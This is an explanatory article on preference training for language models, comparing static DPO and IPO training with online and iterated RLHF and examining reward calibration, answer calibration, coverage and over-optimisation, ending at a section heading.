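# Online and iterative RLHF compared with static preference datasets: effects on reward and calibration

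## Preference training, its kinds of loop, and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices steer the model towards the kind of response people prefer. RLHF comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pre-training) and to imitate examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

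Developers can collect the comparisons once, train on them and stop. They can also run a loop, in which the partly trained model produces new responses, a person or an automated system judges them, and training resumes with the new judgements. Preference training produces a predicted probability that people will prefer one response to another, and a language model also assigns probabilities to its own answers. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a model gives answers with 90% confidence and only 70% of them are right, it is poorly calibrated, and the 90% misleads anyone who relies on it. A loop could in principle improve the responses while making calibration worse.

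### From comparisons to rewards

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a comparison in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. The labeller picks the polite one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how large the difference was or what caused it.

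To get from such records to something a computer can maximise, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

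Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller has a 50% chance of preferring the first of two responses if their rewards are equal, 73% if the first response's reward is one higher, and 88% if it is two higher. The formula therefore allows for labellers who disagree with each other or with themselves. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a labeller perceives each reward with random noise added and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula also assumes a single ranking of all responses, so no set of scores will fit if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

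A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers often take the SFT model and add a layer that outputs one number. They then train the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss, so a single score is not a probability, and a reward model can be calibrated only on pairs of responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward of, say, 3.2 is not the probability that the response is correct, and that an application needing that probability has to fit an extra calibration step.

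### The penalty for moving away

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to score well on it. In this setting people call the language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Maximising the reward alone would go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it has seen, and a policy that strays far enough can reach a stage at which its score keeps rising while true quality falls (over-optimisation). The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

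$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, measured in nats. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference, so a larger β means smaller changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the responses varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few that score highly.

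This objective has an exact solution, and much of what follows depends on its form. The derivation is short in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Divide the objective by −β, and the task becomes minimising the average of $\log\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Fold the reward into the denominator, so that the quantity inside the logarithm is $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Now divide that denominator by a constant $Z(x)$, chosen so that it sums to one over all possible responses and is itself a probability distribution. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

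$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one, the optimal policy splits 73 to 27 in favor of the one with the higher reward at β = 1, and 88 to 12 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

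Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible text. Developers have usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to approach the optimum. This reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores each by its reward minus the KL penalty, and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected. It also clips each update to keep the policy close to the version that produced the samples.

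### Two losses that skip the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. One can then fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Write ρ for the margin by which the policy, relative to the reference model, favours the winner:

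$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\rho)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward, in place of the reward. Each pair's weight in the gradient grows with the implicit reward's error on that pair, so a pair already ranked correctly by a wide margin barely changes the policy. A DPO-trained policy is therefore also a reward model, and we can test the calibration of both its predictions of people's preferences and its answers.

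The weak spot is a pair on which all the labels agree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if one response always wins, Bradley–Terry demands an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss can then always fall a little further by widening the margin, and the optimum gives the loser zero probability at any β. Small samples make this common. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and where a dataset holds one label per pair every observed preference is 0 or 1. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target for the margin:

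$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

When the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the label always favours the first, DPO drives the first response's probability to 100% whatever β is. IPO settles at 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1.

The target margin of 1/(2β) appears in several forms in the literature. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the coefficient τ. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses 1/(2β), while *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, moves β inside the square and sets the target at 1/2, which gives the same margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, use $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, which gives a margin of 1/β, so their β of 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 in the formula above. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*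 (2026) calls β an inverse temperature, but β multiplies the KL penalty and therefore divides the reward in the formula for the optimum, as a temperature does.

The practical difference between DPO and IPO is less clear than the theory suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it on toy problems with three or four possible actions, and left language models to later work. Tang and colleagues compared a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, in a controlled setting and on a summarisation task. Once they had tuned β for each loss, they found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model. One observation in the IPO paper also applies to loops. A separately trained reward model tends to underfit unanimous labels, and its reward gaps stay finite, which restrains the policy trained on it in a way that DPO does not.

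### What "online" can mean

"Online" can describe training with or without new human judgements, even though this is the most important difference between methods. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses "Online-RLHF" for rounds in which people label new outputs. Lambert uses "online" for methods that sample new completions from the model during training, including ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes two distinctions that are often confused. Data is on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. In the usual reinforcement learning sense, training is offline if the dataset stays fixed, and online if interaction continues to produce new data. Neither distinction depends on who or what judges the responses.

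In *static training*, the comparisons are fixed before training starts. DPO and IPO usually work this way. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO recipe samples responses from the reference model, but they expect practitioners to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from quite different models. Even responses from the SFT model represent the policy less and less well as it changes, which is a coverage problem. Static training also changes the penalty, because the KL divergence in the objective averages over the policy's own responses, whereas a static loss measures log-ratios only on stored ones. The ideal minimiser of the DPO loss is exactly the solution that β sets, as Lambert describes, but Tang and colleagues show that the regularisation an offline loss actually applies generally differs from the KL penalty, so a given β does not guarantee a given distance from the reference model.

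*Online training with a frozen reward model* is the standard PPO setup. The policy generates new responses during training, and a reward model fitted beforehand scores them. The policy can therefore learn from far more responses than people labelled, which helps if the reward model generalises well. However, every score still depends on comparisons people made before the loop began, so if the reward model overrates long answers, generating more responses will not correct the error.

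In *iterated RLHF*, people compare responses from the updated policy, and developers retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset and then train the policy again, usually for several rounds. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the new comparisons are meant to keep the reward model calibrated. A reward model fitted to the initial model's responses is trained mostly on low-reward text, so its predictions can drift from human preferences at the high rewards that policy training reaches. They also note that the procedure is expensive and slow.

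Iterative DPO runs DPO in rounds on pairs sampled from the latest policy, and its classification depends on who or what judges the pairs. If people compare them, it adds the same kind of information as iterated RLHF, and refitting the policy refits the implicit reward. If a frozen reward model compares them, the method is online training with a frozen reward model. Discriminator-guided DPO, which Lambert mentions, relabels new samples with a regularly updated reward model, so it comes close to iterated RLHF if people supply the labels for those updates. If another language model is the judge, the added information comes from that model rather than from people. If the policy judges its own responses, the process adds no outside information.

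The policy changes in every row below; the columns give what else changes from round to round.

| Loop | Responses | Human labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static training | Same | Same | None in DPO and IPO |
| Online training with a frozen reward model | New | Same | Same |
| Iterated RLHF | New | New | Retrained |
| Iterative DPO, frozen reward model as judge | New | Same | Same |
| Iterative DPO, people as judges | New | New | Implicit reward only, refitted with the policy |

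### Two kinds of calibration

*Reward calibration* is how closely the preference probabilities implied by a reward model match the rates at which people prefer the responses. If the model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring response in about 80% of the pairs for which $\sigma(\text{reward gap})$ is about 0.8, and the same match holds at other levels. *Answer calibration* is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) divides calibration for language models into calibration of the next token (word fragment) and calibration of answers to questions. "Answer calibration" here means the second kind.

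The common yardstick for both is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made their main measure. Sort the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

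If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, they fall into one bin with accuracy 0.7 and confidence 0.9, and the ECE is 0.2. Adding ten answers at 60% confidence, six of them right, halves the ECE to 0.1, though the first ten are no better calibrated than before. Ten answers are also too few to prove much, because a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right out of ten at 90% confidence about one time in fourteen.

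For a reward model, calibration compares the implied preference probability with the share of pairs in which people agree with the model's preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models, reports this ECE separately from the share of pairs ranked correctly. It counts each pair in both orders, since a 20% chance for one response is an 80% chance for the other. A useless reward model that predicts 50% for every pair therefore has an ECE of zero. *RewardUQ* also measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from training on too few similar comparisons and which calibration does not capture. A prediction of 50% may reflect this uncertainty or a real split in people's preferences, and more labels would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

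A model can have either kind of calibration without the other, which follows from the formula for the optimum. Suppose each question in a set has two candidate answers. The reference model gives the first answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the model's answers are calibrated. Labellers prefer the first answer in 80% of comparisons on every question, perhaps because it sounds better. A perfectly calibrated reward model therefore assigns a reward gap of log 4, about 1.39. At β = 1 the optimum multiplies the odds by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, so the policy now gives the first answer a probability of 90%, though it is still right only 70% of the time. If the policy was trained with DPO, the same network has an implicit reward that predicts labellers' preference rates perfectly and a confidence in the first answer that is 20 points too high. The reverse happens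 if every reward is doubled and β is set to 100. The reward model is then badly overconfident, predicting 94% where labellers agree 80% of the time, but the policy gives the first answer just under 71% and remains nearly calibrated.

Published calibration results also differ in what is being predicted. Chaudhari and colleagues report that an Anthropic reward model, which predicts people's preferences, was well calibrated when trained on helpfulness comparisons alone but underconfident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They also report OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence in its factual answers tracked its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after RLHF.

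### What one temperature can undo

Some miscalibration is easy to repair with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores (logits) by one number $T$ before they become probabilities. A $T$ above one lowers the model's confidence without changing its chosen answer, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues fit $T$ on held-out labelled examples and cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes which answer scores highest.

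Temperature scaling cannot supply discrimination, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The first model assigns 98.8% confidence to each of ten answers, nine of which are right, and 69.2% to each of the other ten, six of which are right. It is overconfident by about nine points in both groups. With $T = 2$, its confidence falls to 90% and 60%, which matches the accuracy of each group, so the ECE falls to zero. The AUROC is 0.70 before and after, and in both cases a user can pick out ten answers that deserve trust.

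The second model gives 90% confidence to all twenty answers. Setting $T = 2$ lowers this to 75%, which again matches the accuracy exactly, so the ECE is again zero. The AUROC is 0.5 before and after, because the five wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones, and rescaling them all by any $T$ leaves them equal. More generally, when each answer has a single yes-or-no confidence, temperature cannot change the order of the answers and so cannot change the AUROC. With more than two options per question, temperature can somewhat reorder confidences across questions, but only through a single parameter.

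So a rise in ECE after preference training can mean a uniform shift that one parameter reverses, or a loss of information that needs retraining or another source of confidence. ECE alone is not enough to tell which has happened. For the reversible case, Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit $T$ come from the same distribution as the model's later inputs. That assumption may not hold in a loop, where the policy changes every round.

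## Training once on a fixed preference dataset

Static training uses pairs of responses that already exist, and the developer often didn't choose who wrote them. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in several of the experiments below, takes its responses from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic HH) has two responses and a single label per prompt. The TL;DR dataset pairs summaries of Reddit posts. A small model trained on such data learns mostly from text it would rarely have written. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, use a common method to narrow the gap between the model's outputs and the data. They fine-tune the model on the winning responses, then use the result as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO.

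For each pair, DPO's gradient pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal force. But Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show in *3D-PROPERTIES* that the loss is more sensitive to the loser's plain probability than to the winner's, by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$. Once the winner is a hundred times as likely as the loser, a tiny change in the loser's probability moves the loss a hundred times as much as the same change in the winner's. They argue that training then mainly suppresses losers, and that winners also become less likely because the two share many words and phrases. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset.

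They reproduced this in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The winners' probability rose, then fell, and the two unseen responses gained what the others lost. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports part of this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. The winners' implicit reward fell below zero, meaning the policy gave them less probability than the reference model did, even as their margin over the losers kept growing.

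DPO can lower the probability of the preferred responses it trains on, but this isn't clearly a fault. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that a reference model fine-tuned on the preferred responses already gives them high probability, so almost any movement away from that model will lower their average log-probability. In their experiments, quality improved at first while this probability fell, then got worse. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that for a simple class of policies, DPO can lower the probability of every response in the dataset while raising that of a better response outside it. This depends on the policy generalising well from the training pairs, because the loss has no term for responses outside the dataset.

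Stopping training when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest works poorly. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on UltraFeedback. The win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply, and the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one. Held-out loss measures how well a policy ranks responses that other models wrote, but users care about the responses it writes itself. A careful developer therefore has to sample responses at several checkpoints and have someone judge them, so even training on a fixed dataset involves some new judgements.

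### One label per pair

Suppose 70% of people would prefer response A to response B, and the dataset has one label for the pair, which favours A. The gap in implicit reward between A and B is $u = \beta\rho$. Because no label favours B, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite $u$, so $u$ can keep growing. The implied probability that a person prefers A, $\sigma(u)$, is 73% at $u = 1$, 95% at $u = 3$ and 99.3% at $u = 5$, and it approaches 100% as $u$ grows. There is a 30% chance that the single label favours B instead, in which case the implied probability moves towards 0% even though most people prefer A.

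Now suppose ten people label the pair and split seven to three. The average loss becomes

$$-0.7\,\log\sigma(u) - 0.3\,\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative is zero where $\sigma(u) = 0.7$, so the gap settles at $u = \ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, and the implied preference probability is correct. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if a share η of labels favours A, the gap settles at $\ln(\eta/(1-\eta))$, and that random labelling mistakes shift this value. If one label in five is flipped by accident, a true 70:30 split becomes 62:38 in the labels, and $u$ settles at 0.49 however many labels the developer buys.

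Ordinary logistic regression routinely learns calibrated probabilities from single yes-or-no outcomes because similar cases share parameters, and a network trained on single preference labels can do the same. If the dataset holds a thousand pairs much like A and B, and 700 of the labels favour the response like A, a network that can't tell the pairs apart will settle near 70%. It can lose this calibration if it memorises individual pairs, which a large model can do in a few epochs. Hu and colleagues show that with one label per pair, the policy that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model. Trained models still resemble their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints on training, such as early stopping and weight decay. So the calibration of a static DPO run depends partly on training not reaching the minimum of the loss.

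IPO has a finite target: if a share $p$ of the labels favours A, its loss is lowest at a margin of $\rho = (p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. The table compares the two methods when the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1.

| Labels on the pair | $\beta\rho$ under DPO | $\beta\rho$ under IPO | Policy's probability for A, DPO | Policy's probability for A, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for A | No limit | 0.5 | Tends to 100% | 99.3% |
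| Ten, split 7:3 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 99.98% | 88% |

IPO moves the policy less in both rows, but it doesn't fix miscalibrated rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its margins imply preference probabilities of 62% and 55%, which are too low. IPO doesn't assume that formula, and its own rule for converting a margin to a preference share, $\tfrac12 + \beta\rho$, gives 100% and 70%. IPO still counts a single label as unanimity and only limits how far that label moves the policy.

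*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends a direct way to restore the missing information, which is to average several annotators' votes into a soft label where those votes exist. Where they don't, a developer can replace each label of 1 with 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0.1 limits the implied probability to 90%, which is a sensible way to prevent infinite margins. But the probability still reaches 90% for every memorised pair, including those on which people are evenly divided.

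Cal-DPO, the method of Xiao and colleagues, tackles the sinking winners. DPO and IPO depend only on the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, so both can fall together without raising the loss. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the two values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Cal-DPO adds a target for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(a_w - a_l) + \left(a_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(a_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

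With Cal-DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rises during training and stays positive. On grade-school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark), DPO lowered the starting model's accuracy from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. On TL;DR, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 57.6% with DPO and 59.4% with Cal-DPO. DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, which would explain the maths results, since the preferred response to a maths problem is often the one correct answer.

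Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated when it has the same scale as the true reward, and they explicitly distinguish this from the calibration of a model's confidence in its answers. It also differs from reward calibration in the sense of matching preference rates. Because they don't have true rewards, they assign +½ to every winner and −½ to every loser. The gap is then 1 for every pair, which under Bradley–Terry means that 73% of people agree with the label, whether the real figure is 55% or 99%.

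### Responses outside the data

More labels per pair would correct the errors described so far, but would not help with responses that appear in no pair. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with an example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). One prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains only one comparison, in which the first response beats the second.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
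|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | α | 0 | 1 − α |
| The policy from RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends on the log-ratio of the first response minus that of the second. If the policy gives the second response zero probability, this difference is infinite and the loss is zero for any positive probability α on the first response. At α = 0.01, the policy produces the third response 99% of the time, although nobody has judged it and the reference model never produces it. The RLHF objective rules this out because any positive probability on the third response makes the KL penalty infinite.

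The same thing happens when the labels for a pair split 7:3. At β = 1 the loss requires only that the policy favour the first response over the second by 7 to 3. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with 0 for an unseen third response, satisfy this, and so do 0.07, 0.03 and 0.9. An ordinary reward model's scores can shift together harmlessly, but in DPO the scores are also log-probabilities. The probabilities must sum to one, so lowering both known responses raises an unseen one. Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this for datasets with conflicting preferences. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree, and DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC all put substantial probability on paths absent from the data.

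The severity of this problem depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in a dataset represent those the trained policy will produce. Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model and measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. Global coverage means that a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ bounds this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

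Their main result separates static from online methods. Suppose the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses. Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, some policies meet the same error condition but have an objective value of minus infinity, and IPO fails in the same way. Online RLHF, by which they mean online training with a frozen reward model, needs only local coverage. Its KL penalty uses the policy's own samples, so if the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the final policy stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference model.

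For language models, the global coverage constant is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ responses that are ten tokens long. At least one of them must have a probability below $10^{-47}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{47}$ and the guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful. The online guarantee is better but still loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20 nats, and Song and colleagues note that even a modest divergence can permit an exponentially large probability ratio on individual responses. They also assume bounded rewards, which developers get in practice by clipping or normalising the scores. The minus infinity comes from the KL term in the objective, so the theorem proves that DPO can end up arbitrarily far from the reference model, but it doesn't prove that the responses there are bad.

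An experiment suggests that the missing penalty matters. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled responses from the policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, HyPO cut the divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so the penalty explains only part of the difference. *The Importance of Online Data* also takes the accuracy of the reward as given. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar notion of local coverage and derives guarantees for the whole learning process.

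Uneven coverage can cause harm even among responses that appear in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy too inflexible to fit all three. When some pairs are much more common than others, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward to 0.895, below its starting value. When each pair appears equally often, DPO raises the average to 1.17. The frequency of a pair in a static dataset often reflects only how the data were collected.

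### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in the ordinary set-up, which uses a separate reward model. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human labeller, and a proxy reward model was trained on its labels. DPO trains no separate reward model, so one might hope that it avoids over-optimisation.

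Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each method. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, and recorded the KL divergence at four points during the single epoch and at the end. For all three methods, quality rose with divergence, peaked and then fell. With looser KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the epoch, so training on the remaining three quarters of the data made them worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO deteriorated less than DPO and SLiC, and at the largest size it showed little or no over-optimisation.

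They found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits here, with win rate in place of gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted, and quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this particular curve.

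The usual training statistics did not show where the win rate peaked, which makes a run hard to monitor. Among models of the same size, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had no discernible relationship with the win rate, and neither did the training loss. Response length accounted for some of the decline, since the implicit reward tracked length more closely in the weaker models, but the win rate still rose and then fell when length was penalised.

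These results come from models that are small by today's standards, and they rely on GPT-4 rather than human judgment. But Barla and colleagues saw the same rise-and-fall pattern in 2026 with newer models and a different dataset.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means optimising a cautious estimate of the reward that is lower where there is less relevant data. If two responses have nearly equal estimated rewards, a pessimistic method picks the one whose estimate is much more certain. Methods that choose new responses to label often do the opposite, because a label is most informative where the estimate is uncertain. In theory, pessimism means the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy. If that policy always gives one response, and that response makes up a tenth of the dataset, the coverage constant is 10, no matter how many bad responses the dataset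 lacks.

Several methods apply this idea to DPO. χ²PO changes the regulariser to penalise large probability ratios more heavily, and DPO+SFT adds a term for imitating good responses. The guarantees for both require knowing the distribution that produced the responses, or having a good approximation of it, and developers have neither for a dataset partly written by GPT-4. PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, avoids this requirement. It splits the dataset into a few parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and scores every response by the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction, so responses on which the policies disagree become rare. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model, against 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. Its win rate levelled off over the epochs in which DPO's fell.

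Generation is slower with PEPO, and each policy sees only part of the data, so splitting it too finely makes the results worse. The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses. PEPO also produces a rule for combining several policies rather than a single set of weights, so Barla and colleagues recommend it for the last step of training, not an intermediate one. That makes it awkward in a loop, where each round starts from the previous round's model. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) bases its pessimism on conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets with guaranteed error rates from a finite sample. Those guarantees assume that old and new examples are interchangeable, and a changing policy undermines that assumption.

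### The case for a fixed dataset

Static training can go wrong in many ways, but its low cost is the easiest argument for it. As Zeng and colleagues describe, DPO keeps no reward model in memory and generates no text during training, so it is much easier to implement than PPO. The preference labels also need to be paid for only once.

A fixed dataset also makes experiments comparable. Rafailov and colleagues trained 63 combinations of method, penalty strength (β) and model size on the same preference pairs, so the differences between them can't come from the data. In an online loop, changing β changes the responses the policy generates, and so the data for later rounds.

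A fixed dataset is also easier to audit. Before training starts, a reviewer can read the comparisons, count how often the longer response wins, and remove labels that look wrong. In online or iterative training, most of the data doesn't exist until the model generates it. Errors in the original labels remain in a static run, but because the run never trains on its own output, bad behavior the policy learns can't carry over into later training examples.

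The loss in quality from training on a fixed dataset can be moderate. In a comparison on Anthropic HH that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 preferred the PPO-trained model's response 42% of the time and the DPO-trained model's 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO and DPO differ in their algorithm as well as in where their responses come from, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fresh responses.

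## Replacing stored responses with the model's own: what controlled comparisons show

To isolate the effect of fresh responses, an experiment must hold the loss, the model and the human labels fixed and change only the source of the responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Both policies used the IPO loss. The static policy learned from stored pairs of responses. The online policy generated two new responses to each prompt, and a frozen preference model picked the winner. Neither policy received new human labels.

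### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of a human labeller. They trained this gold model on people's choices and then used it to relabel every stored pair. They trained the static policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online arm, they trained a proxy with 770 million parameters to predict the gold model's choices on those pairs, then used it to label the fresh responses. The policies also had 770 million parameters. The four tasks were TL;DR summarisation, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots.

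They scored each checkpoint by how often the gold model preferred its responses to those of a fixed policy trained online against the gold model itself. They plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model so that the methods could be compared at equal divergence. Both methods over-optimise, so a comparison at one arbitrary stopping point could have favoured either.

The win rate rose and then fell in both arms, but the online policy reached a higher peak on all four tasks. It also generally did better at the same divergence. The gap was wide for summarisation and helpfulness and narrower for the other two tasks. If anything, the tuning favoured the static arm, because Tang and colleagues pooled its results over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but ran the online arm with one fixed configuration.

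Online training helps in these comparisons even though each new response receives only a predicted score from a reward model fitted to the old labels. The benefit would be less surprising in a video game, where each new attempt receives a true score. If the reward model's quality were the only limit on performance, new responses might have added nothing.

### Five explanations and their tests

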